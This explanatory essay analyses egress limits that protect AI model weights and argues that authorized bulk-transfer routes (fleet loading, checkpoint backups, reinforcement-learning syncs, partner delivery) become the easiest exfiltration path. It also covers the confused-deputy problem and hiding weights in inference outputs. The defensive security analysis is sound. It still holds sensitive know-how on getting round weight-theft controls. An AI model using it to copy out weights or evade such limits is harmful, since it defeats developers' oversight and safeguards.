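# Authorized bulk transfers of AI model weights and how they bypass egress limits

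## Why developers limit the data that can leave, and why the limit needs exceptions

The AI model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The weights hold most of what the developer paid for, and anyone with a full copy can run the model without the developer. Companies therefore try to keep the weights on an isolated set of machines, called a secure enclave, and at least one large developer now also caps how much data can leave the enclave per second. This cap is called an egress limit (egress means outgoing network traffic). It slows the theft of weights without holding up the text sent to customers, because the weights are so much larger. But the developer also has to copy the weights to the servers that answer customers, to backups, to other sites and to partner companies. These authorized bulk transfers of whole copies are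 too large for a cap sized for text, so the developer has to exempt them, and the cap does not slow an attacker who controls an exempt transfer.

### What a thief gains

An intruder with a stolen password still has to reach the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. A thief who steals the weights can run the model on outside machines, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company launched its Claude Opus 4 model, argues that the thief would then have the long, unhindered access needed to get serious help with chemical or biological weapons.

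For example, two Claude models from 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have the same weights, according to the rud.is blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 generally, but only invited customers may use Mythos 5. The models differ in their classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who took the weights would not get the classifiers.

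Stealing a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it. In its report on securing model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone with the weights needs only the computers to run them and the model's architecture, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law treat unauthorized exfiltration (secret removal) of weights as a "critical safety incident".

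### Size divided by rate

The size of model weights gives defenders an advantage. Most secrets on a company network are small, and an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. But MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes "multi-terabyte" weights. By comparison, a 500-word answer from a model is about three kilobytes.

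The time a copy takes to leave is its size divided by the rate:

time = size ÷ rate

A model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it under an egress limit of 1 megabyte per second takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Copying it over an ordinary data-center link of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second takes 160 seconds, or 1/12,500 as long. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular company's model or network.

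The 23 days are also a best case for the defender, since a thief need not take all the data. RAND notes that models still work decently with each weight cut to four bits, which halves the example to 1 terabyte and the time to under 12 days. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for any one request, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might already be dangerous. RAND advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory, which for the example means at most 200 gigabytes and a little over two days.

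Whichever figure one prefers, the limit only buys time. If nobody looks at the traffic, the thief simply finishes later.

### Greenblatt's upload limit

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt examined whether a company could tightly cap outgoing data and still sell text, though he expected the basic idea to be well known already. He considered the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the inference servers (the machines that run the finished model), and asked whether limiting the data that leaves the building could still keep the weights inside.

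Greenblatt compares all the text a model will ever send out with the size of the model. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are findings about how to spend a training budget, a developer gives a model about one parameter for every twenty tokens of training text. A developer that expected to generate vastly more text than the model had trained on would have done better to spend more on training. So for a lab's best model, Greenblatt reasoned, the number of tokens generated and the number of parameters might be roughly similar. Prompts don't need to be sent out, since the customer already has them.

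He then proposed compressing the output by putting a weaker model, whose theft would not matter much, on both sides of the boundary and sending only the information needed to correct its predictions. His example was a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, all those books compress to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token but thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model.

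Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the scheme could, relatively cheaply, make getting past the data center's physical security the only way to extract the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. He also wrote that he was not a security expert, and that the argument fits a lab's most powerful model better than the cheaper models that generate most of the text.

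Later traffic estimates weaken the case for relying on the limit alone. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimate that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is roughly 1 terabyte. A developer cannot set the limit below what it has to send its customers, so on these numbers the limit alone would delay a thief by about one day. A commenter on the post, using other public figures, guessed that each data center outputs 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that a model is 1 to 10 terabytes, which gives a similar result.

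Compressing the text allows a tighter limit. Rinberg and colleagues used small language models tuned to particular subjects to shrink real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size. At that ratio, a terabyte a day becomes 90 gigabytes, or about 1 megabyte per second. That is roughly the limit in the running example, so a very large text service might manage with it if everything compressed that well and traffic never spiked. The researchers shrank mathematics and coding answers to about 3% by having the model rewrite them more briefly, which loses the original wording. Another method, in which a small model sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions, compressed answers much further but worked on only some problems.

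Another commenter objected that a thief who used a full day's allowance would have to crowd out every paying customer, and somebody would notice. That seems right, and Rinberg and colleagues agreed. A careful thief can use only the gap between the cap and the real traffic, for as long as the theft goes unnoticed. The researchers therefore treat the limit as a backstop that allows time to detect a theft and respond to it.

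### Which attackers, and how tight a cap

How tight the cap should be depends on who the attackers are. The usual terms come from RAND, which sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year. SL5 should withstand the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach it.

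RAND suggested numerical limits for the middle levels. At SL3, one option for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights is an environment whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware enforces a cap that covers every connection out of the protected machines. RAND suggests 5% per year but notes that the threshold needs more research. For the 2-terabyte example, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. This cap allows about one 500-word answer per second for everything those machines serve, and is some 300 times tighter than the megabyte per second above.

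Some of the experts RAND interviewed called rate limits an incredibly useful tool that would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The traffic estimates suggest that the two groups may have had different services in mind. A research cluster that returns a few charts a day needs only kilobytes per second, far less than a popular chatbot.

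### From proposal to practice

Anthropic announced its own limit in May 2025, as part of the security protections for Claude Opus 4. Most of these followed practices at other security-conscious companies. Anthropic singled out the egress bandwidth controls as more specific to protecting weights and called them "preliminary".

The company gave three reasons for the controls. First, building them had forced it to find out how data was flowing out of its systems, which immediately helped its detection work. Second, it expected to lower the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after breaking into many of its other systems. In 2025, this argument was still partly a prediction. Third, the company thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and the limits were practice for that.

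By February 2026, Anthropic's risk report listed egress controls first among its notable weight-security measures and no longer called them "preliminary". Anthropic still claimed only that they make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". Neither document gives the rate limit. In both, Anthropic aims to protect against criminals, corporate spies and less sophisticated insiders, but not against states that specifically target it or insiders with standing access to the systems that handle weights. This is roughly RAND's SL3, except that it excludes some of the insiders SL3 covers.

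Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to stop those excluded attackers, whose operations they treat as comparable to a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI labs to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. The standard takes the form of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft that its writers expect to refine a good deal.

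Under the catalogue's entry SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", Thiergart and colleagues ask for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a "Weight Enclave", their version of the secure enclave. The limit has to hold even if every other defense has failed and nobody has noticed the attempt. They leave each organization to set the limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

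They also state their assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and say that an organization needs other controls where this isn't true. The assumption holds more easily for their main case, a lab whose models do AI research in-house, than for a business that sends the public a terabyte of text every day. The lab can keep data-heavy work inside the enclave and remove the model's intermediate reasoning before anything leaves.

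### The developer's own copies

These schemes all work because the weights are large, but the developer has to move the same weights. At 1 megabyte per second, copying a model to a second site takes 23 days. The copy uses the entire allowance during that time, so customers get no answers. Copying it to five new sites, one after another, takes nearly four months. Under RAND's suggested SL4 cap, the first copy would take 20 years, and the model would be long obsolete by then.

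Raising the limit for everyone would remove the protection. Developers can instead let some traffic use an exempt route with a higher cap or none, or carry the weights out by hand, as Thiergart and colleagues require for anything above their cap. RAND's rule for authorized full copies is separate from its output caps and requires several people to approve each copy. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work, but did not say whether the egress limit was one of those controls.

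An exempt route lets the new site receive its model in 160 seconds. Anyone else who can start a transfer on that route and choose its destination can get the model just as quickly.

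## What counts as an authorized bulk transfer

An authorized bulk transfer moves a full or nearly full copy of a model's weights out of a secure enclave, with the developer's permission. Each part of this definition takes some judgment to apply.

The threshold for a "nearly full" transfer is debatable. RAND was unsure whether 1% of a model's weights needs protection. Its tenfold safety margin on model size suggests counting any transfer of more than a tenth of the weights as nearly full.

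RAND's SL4 benchmark also lets a developer treat either a single server or a whole data center as one protected enclave, with the output cap applied at its edge. Loading the weights onto ten servers takes ten transfers across a boundary if each server is its own enclave, but may take only one if the data center is the enclave. Two companies with the same traffic could therefore count very different numbers of bulk transfers.

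Finally, the permission has to cover sending the weights to that specific destination. Many people with access to the weights do not have this permission, or should not have it.

### Using, copying and sending

"Access" to the weights can mean permission to use them where they are, to copy them within the enclave, or to send a copy to machines outside it.

Most people who work with a model only need to use it. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, customers can only exchange text with the model. Researchers who fine-tune it (train it further) go through a narrow interface that takes in data and returns results but never the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code under an output cap, and up to 50 may handle the weights directly on a network with no outside connections.

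Using weights can easily turn into copying them because, as RAND points out, code that reads a single weight can run repeatedly until it has read them all. Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their internals load the full weights, so they would break RAND's SL3 rules.

A second copy inside the enclave gives thieves one more target but stays behind the egress limit, while a copy sent to another site is no longer protected by that limit. RAND doesn't separate permission to make copies inside the enclave from permission to send them out. It allows 20 people to make copies, and its rule for full copies covers both duplicating a production model and setting up a new data center. Separating the two permissions seems worthwhile, because an engineer who wants a second copy for a large experiment doesn't need to send weights out of the enclave.

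The permission to send is also easy to overlook, since the account that has it may be unable to read the weights. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* is software for moving weights between servers. Its control plane (the part that controls which transfers happen) finds a server with the right weights and connects it to the server that needs them, but the weights never pass through the control plane. Whoever runs such a system could send a whole model somewhere without opening a file, and a list of everyone who can read the weights might leave that person out.

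### Loading an inference fleet

The inference fleet is the set of servers that answer customer requests. Each server needs the model in the memory of its GPUs (the chips that run it). A person may start the first load, but software starts most later ones, for example when traffic rises, a server crashes or the fleet moves to a new version.

The first server has to get the weights from storage, which may be a registry (a central store of model files) or a disk in the same cluster. NVIDIA gives the example of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, which takes up 806 GiB (about 865 GB). If ten servers each fetched it from outside, they would download about 8 TiB of identical data. ModelExpress has one server download the model, and the others read it from a shared cache.

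Once one server is running, the next can copy the weights directly from the first one's GPU memory instead of loading them from storage. The servers use RDMA, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its processor. NVIDIA moved DeepSeek-V4 Pro between servers this way in under 10 seconds, at more than 86 gigabytes per second, and cut the total start-up time from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. The new server can then supply the weights to later ones, so a larger fleet has more machines that can send out the whole model. ModelExpress checks that the two servers have matching models and settings so that the copy will work, but it doesn't use this check to determine whether the new server should have the weights.

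Afterward, each server keeps the weights in GPU memory for as long as it runs, and the cache keeps a copy on disk. A server that streams the weights from a storage bucket directly into its GPUs leaves no copy on its own disk.

If the whole fleet sits in one enclave, only the first download of the weights crosses the enclave's boundary, and it is inbound. But the registry that supplies the weights also has to be guarded, and if it is a separate enclave, that download is an authorized bulk transfer out of the registry.

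The amounts transferred are likely to grow. LMSYS (2026), which develops open software for running models, describes Kimi K3 as the first open-source model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each.

### Checkpoint backups

Training a large model can take months, and machines often fail during that time. Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, according to *MoFa* (2025). So the training software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, and after a failure it restarts from the latest one.

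Besides the weights, these checkpoints hold the random-number seeds and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two extra numbers per weight, so a training checkpoint can be several times the size of the finished model. The checkpoint is also worth more to a thief, who could use it to continue the training.

How often to save is a small optimization problem. Each save costs time, but a longer gap means redoing more work after a failure. By *Checkmate* (2025)'s estimate, a single failure in the Llama 3 run cost 4,096 GPU-hours on average with a save every 30 minutes. If failures come at random, the best interval is roughly:

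interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), engineers training on 504 GPUs measured save times of 18 to 31.7 seconds and used 56.2 hours as the time between failures. With those figures, the formula gives a save every 45 to 60 minutes. They had been saving every 2.2 hours and cut this to 81.5 minutes, at which point saves and lost work took up 1.82% of their time, against a theoretical best of 1.72%. The developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, used the same kind of formula and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, or 30 a day (*Every Activation Boosted*, 2025).

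The checkpoints may also be stored in several places on purpose. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a system that keeps them in a machine's own memory, in the memory of other machines, and in a third tier for when a whole rack fails. In tests on models with 20 billion parameters, fetching a checkpoint took about 5 seconds from local memory, 10 seconds from another machine and 19 seconds from the third tier.

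Most of these copies never leave the training cluster, so by the definition they are copies inside the enclave. A backup becomes an authorized bulk transfer when the developer sends it elsewhere, such as to another building in case of fire or to a long-term archive. Developers can do this far less often than they save checkpoints, because fires are much rarer than machine failures, which happen every few hours. A developer who sends one checkpoint a day off site would lose at most a day of training in a fire.

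### Replication between sites

A developer that opens a new data center has to send each model there at least once. An engineer usually plans the transfer, and it may not happen again until the next model. Reinforcement learning requires far more transfers.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The trainer and the machines that generate the attempts ("generators") are often separate. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes over 70% of the time and suits different hardware. Generation can run on idle customer-facing servers or in other data centers. After every training step the generators need the new weights, and the training software sends them without anybody asking.

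*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters this way, using generators run by volunteers around the world. Each update sent 62 gigabytes over the internet and took 14 minutes on average. In one of the two main runs, a training step took about 22 minutes, so a full copy of the model was being sent out almost two-thirds of the time. The relay servers kept the last five versions, or about 310 gigabytes. This was not a security problem, because the company, Prime Intellect, was going to publish the model anyway.

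Weight updates inside a single cluster take seconds. Moonshot updates its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds, according to the documentation for *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026). LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes how engineers cut an update of the same model from 53 seconds to 7.2 by having every training process send its own share, instead of having a few send everything. Each training process had to hold an extra 32-gigabyte piece of the model in main memory.

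The software in *fabric-lib* (2025) transfers a model of this size from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs in 1.3 seconds. It writes directly into the memory of the generating GPUs, which don't detect the transfer, so a defender could record it only at the sending end or in the network.

At these speeds, sending data over the network no longer takes up most of the update time. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes to six inference engines after every step. The data takes about 0.7 seconds to reach each receiving machine, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software also has to gather, convert and load the weights.

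Transfers over long distances are slower. Jiang and colleagues needed 87.5 minutes to move a trillion-parameter checkpoint between two Amazon cloud regions, which is too slow to do after every training step. But in six open-weight models, they found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored weights changed in a step.

Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains why a typical reinforcement-learning step leaves a typical stored weight unchanged. Trainers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds off any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A typical weight is around 0.019, so a change has to reach about 0.00007 to register. A typical step changes a weight by about 0.000003, or 25 times less.

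Companies therefore send a full copy occasionally and only the differences in between. In Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full checkpoint is 1,024 GiB and the average difference is 20.3 GiB, or 1.98% of that. Over 50 steps, this cuts the traffic between regions by about 94%, from 50 TiB to roughly 3 TiB. Hugging Face's version sends a full copy with every tenth update by default.

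The table compares some of the reported times with how long one copy of the same weights would take under the 1-megabyte-per-second limit from the earlier example.

| Model | Size | Route | Reported time | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (NVIDIA) | 865 GB | One inference server to another | Under 10 seconds | 10 days |
| Kimi K2 (LMSYS) | About 1 TB | Trainers to generators | 7.2 seconds | 12 days |
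| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (*FlashNext-RL*) | 260 GB | Trainer to six engines | 15–18 seconds | 3 days |
| Nemotron-3 Super (Jiang and colleagues) | 247 GB | Between two cloud regions | 12.5 minutes | 3 days |
| INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar and colleagues) | 62 GB | Over the internet to volunteers | 14 minutes | 17 hours |

All five models have open weights, so their engineers could focus on speed without having to keep the weights secret. A company with secret weights has the same engineering problem, but it must also decide which of these flows may cross its enclave's boundary.

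After an update, each group of generators holds the complete current model. In Hugging Face's design, the generators also keep a second full copy in main memory, to which they apply the next difference. The intermediate storage bucket holds the full snapshots and the differences until someone deletes them.

### Delivery to partners

Some developers also sell their models through another company's cloud or rent its machines for training. Both involve transfers that, unlike the others, put the weights on machines the developer doesn't run.

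Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several developers. AWS says in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it keeps a separate deployment account for each developer and that developers can't access these accounts. This protects customers' data from the developer, but it also means the developer can't log in to see where its weights are or delete them.

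When a developer has a new model version to sell, it sends the partner only the finished weights, without the optimizer state. The partner then loads them onto its own inference fleet as often as its traffic demands, so one delivery may lead to many copies that the developer never starts or sees.

Training with a partner requires much more frequent deliveries. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trained its model while Fireworks AI ran the generators in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the new weights to a shared storage bucket as compressed differences, which took up a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. It also moved checkpoints across regions whenever it wanted to evaluate one.

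Baseten, another hosting company, sells a similar service. The customer's trainer publishes each full checkpoint or weight difference once, and Baseten distributes it to separate clusters in under 40 seconds, according to its *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*.

### Hard cases

A simple test is that a transfer is bulk if it leaves a usable full copy of the weights somewhere new. It works for the four kinds above, but some other transfers are harder to classify.

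Instead of changing all of a model's weights, a developer can use a method called LoRA to train an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts how the base model behaves. In *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), the full adapter is 139.5 megabytes and a compressed update to it is 2.3 megabytes. Even the full adapter would take less than two and a half minutes to send at the limit of 1 megabyte per second. Sending it is not a bulk transfer, because an adapter does nothing without its base model. The adapter may still be secret, though, and the egress limit does little to protect it from a thief who already has the base model, for instance because that model is public.

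The compressed differences from reinforcement learning are harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues note that a difference fits only the version it came from, so on its own it doesn't give anyone a model, and at 1% or 2% of the full size it falls below any sensible threshold. But for someone who has the previous version, it is as good as a full copy of the new one. It is probably best to treat the first full copy as the bulk transfer and each difference as a renewal of it. A developer should then keep guarding outdated full copies, since a thief can update one with a few small files.

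The format of the difference also affects how much of the model it reveals. Hugging Face's files contain the new values of the changed weights, so each file reveals about 1% of the model, and a long series could reveal much more if different weights change each time. Jiang and colleagues mostly send only which bits to flip, and anyone without a weight's old value can learn very little about it from that. These files are also small enough that updates might fit under the limit without an exemption, a possibility that comes up again with proposals for isolated sites.

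Gradients are the adjustments that a training step calculates, one for each weight. They take up about as much space as the model but contain none of its weights. A site that has the starting checkpoint and receives every gradient can work out the new weights, and *Checkmate* uses this to back up a training run by copying gradients over the network. Gradients are therefore like the compressed differences but far bigger. A developer who trains one model across two sites may need to exempt them from the egress limit, which would leave a route with enough capacity to send the weights. Methods such as DiLoCo can reduce this traffic by up to a hundredfold, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, but each site still needs its own full copy of the model to train.

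A machine snapshot is a saved image of a computer's disk or memory, which operators make for routine backups and repairs. If the machine was running the model, the snapshot may well contain the weights. In that case, it puts a full copy somewhere new, which makes it a bulk transfer, but hardly an authorized one, since whoever approved the snapshot may not have considered what was in it. RAND's SL2 benchmark prohibits copying the weights in a way that turns them into an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system. To comply, a developer has to judge a file by its contents, not by the name of the job that made it.

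The last case is an encrypted copy sent without its key. Strictly, it fails the test, because nobody at the destination can use it yet. RAND recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, in its SL2 benchmark and in *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, so most authorized transfers should take this form while they are under way. It makes more sense to count them as bulk transfers from the start, because once the encrypted file is outside, a thief who has it needs only the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, too small for any practical egress limit to slow its transfer.

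### More copies to guard

Each bulk transfer creates another copy of the weights that someone has to protect, and that copy may be less secure than the original. RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if a system is otherwise very secure.

Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of theft per year and that the thefts are independent. The chance of losing at least one of *n* copies is then:

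1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1% with one copy, about 10% with ten, and about 39% with fifty. The 1% is invented, and real copies aren't independent. Ten servers under the same administrator may well be compromised together, so they count as more like one copy, while a forgotten backup under someone else's control counts as an additional copy. The number of separately managed places probably matters more than the number of files.

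At SL2, RAND similarly recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, because many other protections depend on this. It still expects untracked copies, for example when a researcher copies the weights to another server to work with them, so the developer should either block such copies or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't simply add another. Whoever approves a full copy also sets the number of copies in advance.

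This is hard to reconcile with software like ModelExpress, in which every new server becomes another source. A developer can resolve the conflict by defining the whole data center as the enclave, so that a thousand servers count as one location. But then the egress limit doesn't restrict copying between those servers, and the developer has to guard every machine there as carefully as the weights.

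## The argument that the exempt route becomes the easiest way out

An egress limit protects the weights only on the connections it covers. The argument that authorized bulk transfers undo this protection has five premises:

1. A developer's ordinary operations need full copies of the weights to leave the secure enclave.
2. The developer therefore has to exempt at least one route from the egress limit.
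3. The exempt route can carry a copy in minutes that would take weeks under the limit.
4. Mostly software and accounts guard that route, with no physical cap behind them.
5. Anyone who takes over the route's control plane gets its authority to send the weights.

If all five are true, the weights are only as safe as the weakest exempt route, however tight the limit is everywhere else.

How much this matters depends on how hard it is to take over the exempt route. For any route out of the enclave:

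time to steal = time to gain control of the route + size ÷ rate

An egress limit lengthens only the time an attacker spends copying the weights. In the example of a 2-terabyte model, copying takes 23 days on a limited route and 160 seconds on an exempt one, so the exempt route is quicker unless gaining control of it takes the attacker 23 days longer. Under RAND's cautious assumption that a thief needs only a tenth of the data, that margin shrinks to a little over two days. The copying times are simple arithmetic, so the disagreement is probably about how long it takes to gain control of the exempt route and whether anyone notices in the meantime.

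### Whether the developer needs an exempt route

A developer that trained and served its model in one building, and kept no backup elsewhere, might never need to send out a full copy. Greenblatt suggested in the Redwood Research post that a developer with separate training and inference sites could carry the weights between them physically. So the premise that full copies have to leave over a network depends on how companies currently work, which they could change, though with some drawbacks. But any developer that updates several sites a day, or sells through partners, will find these network transfers hard to avoid.

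Research institutions that move very large datasets faced a similar problem earlier. Slides from ESnet (2019), the US Department of Energy's network for scientific research, describe a design called the Science DMZ, which puts data transfer machines on a "clean, high-bandwidth" path to the outside, separate from the firewall that protects the rest of the campus. Each service has its own security rules. According to the slides, most of a supercomputer center's network ends up inside the Science DMZ once engineers have connected everything, as it should. A copied file would harm a supercomputer center less than an AI company. But a training cluster is built much like a supercomputer, so a company's narrow exemption may well grow into a wide one.

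The published schemes for limiting egress get their guarantees by leaving exempt routes out. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reason in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This limit depends on the total outflow, so if the developer also sends a 2-terabyte model to another site that day, a thief could have taken up to 2.01 terabytes.

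*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a defense against an attacker who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The defense reruns a random sample of the answers on a separate, trusted server, using the same random seed, and flags answers that the model was unlikely to have produced. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

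That scheme assumes that the server handling customer requests is the only way out, and that every outgoing message matches an incoming request. A weight transfer doesn't answer a customer's request, so it would have to leave some other way. The paper mentions stolen backups as a separate problem that conventional security can partly address. That is a reasonable limit on scope, but it means that the better the scheme works, the more attractive the exempt route becomes.

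Exceptions also seem hard to get rid of. Anthropic's 2025 list of remaining security work has one item on exceptions and bypasses and another on better metrics for making sure that staff resolve exceptions on time. The list doesn't mention weight pipelines, but it is evidence that exceptions are a burden even at a company that takes security seriously and had just added more than 100 controls.

The US government's catalogue of security controls also requires organizations to keep track of exceptions. According to the text reproduced on the Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)* page, an organization must document every exception to its traffic rules, including the need behind it and how long that need will last. It must then review the exceptions regularly and remove those it can no longer justify. The rule suggests that most organizations don't remove exceptions without prompting.

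### Minutes instead of weeks

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues classify thefts by speed. A fast theft finishes before a human can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to act. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may be out of date. An egress limit is useful because it turns fast thefts into intermediate ones. An exempt route makes the theft fast again, so it will probably finish before anyone reads the alert.

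Putting a higher cap on the exempt route doesn't solve this, because the route still has to let a whole model through in a reasonable time, and a thief needs only one. A daily quota might help a little. A 100-gigabit link could carry 540 copies of the example model a day, and a developer that needs 40 could block the rest. If the quota had no slack, a stolen copy would leave one site without its update, and somebody there ought to notice. But transfers fail and have to start again, so the quota would need some slack, and a stolen copy could fit within it.

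The exempt route's speed advantage matters less for small models. In a later note on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that upload limits now looked "somewhat less compelling" because companies, OpenAI in particular, had moved toward smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte each, those 100 gigabytes would take 8 seconds to send on the fast link and about 28 hours at 1 megabyte per second. An attacker who can stay hidden that long might not bother with the exempt route. Greenblatt thought the move to smaller models was partly offset because developers don't usually have to send customers the model's intermediate reasoning, which allows a tighter limit.

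So the argument applies most strongly to the largest models, which are also the ones that an egress limit protects best.

### What guards the exempt route

A developer can build an ordinary egress limit into the hardware. Greenblatt proposed cables that are physically incapable of a high upload rate, with several independent devices measuring the traffic. Neither this design nor the hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues ask for works on an exempt route, where the cable has to be fast. The cable can't distinguish a legitimate transfer from a theft. They differ only in who made the request, which file it named and where the file was to go, and software checks those details.

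One objection is that both ends of the route have their own protections. Suppose the fast link is a private line that connects only two of the developer's data centers. An attacker who takes over the control plane can put an extra copy in the second data center, but still has to get it out past that site's egress limit. This seems to be the best reply to the argument, though it depends on where the route can physically lead.

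Many routes don't have a fixed destination, though. On a public cloud, the same connection can reach any customer's account, depending on a setting. MITRE ATT&CK's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, warns that a defender who watches for large transfers out of the cloud may miss a copy sent to another account on the same cloud. Such copies can use the provider's internal addresses and "blend into normal traffic". To detect them, the entry recommends looking for backups, snapshots and files shared with outside accounts, which depends far more on knowing who receives the data than on how much data there is.

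The sender can also encrypt the weights so that only the intended recipient can read them, which makes a diverted file useless to a thief. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to arrive at a chip encrypted and the chip to decrypt them only internally, so that even the computer around it never holds a readable copy.

They also report that today's chips fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor, and vendors don't claim to protect against physical attacks. The chips also can't stop what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which an attacker gets data out by combining several individually authorized operations.

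Even with perfect chips, someone has to decide whose key to encrypt the weights for. If the control plane decides, an attacker who has taken it over can name a new recipient and receive a copy they can decrypt. Encryption therefore weakens the argument only if a separate system that the attacker doesn't control makes this decision.

### The confused deputy

The last premise concerns an attacker who takes over the control plane, but sometimes an attacker only needs to be able to send it a request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

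The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it a license to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

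The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It needed the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own license to write the statistics, and it had no way to keep the two permissions apart.

A transfer service can have the same flaw. It needs permission to read the stored weights and to use the exempt route, and it copies files to the destinations employees request. If it checks only its own permissions, an employee who has neither permission can request a copy of the weights, and the service will send them. The employee doesn't have to break into anything, and the logs show a transfer by a trusted service.

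In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra license. Similarly, engineers might build a transfer service without strict checks on who asks for what, because it handles only log files and research data. The service becomes dangerous when someone lets it read the weights or exempts its route from the limit, and that person may never look at its code.

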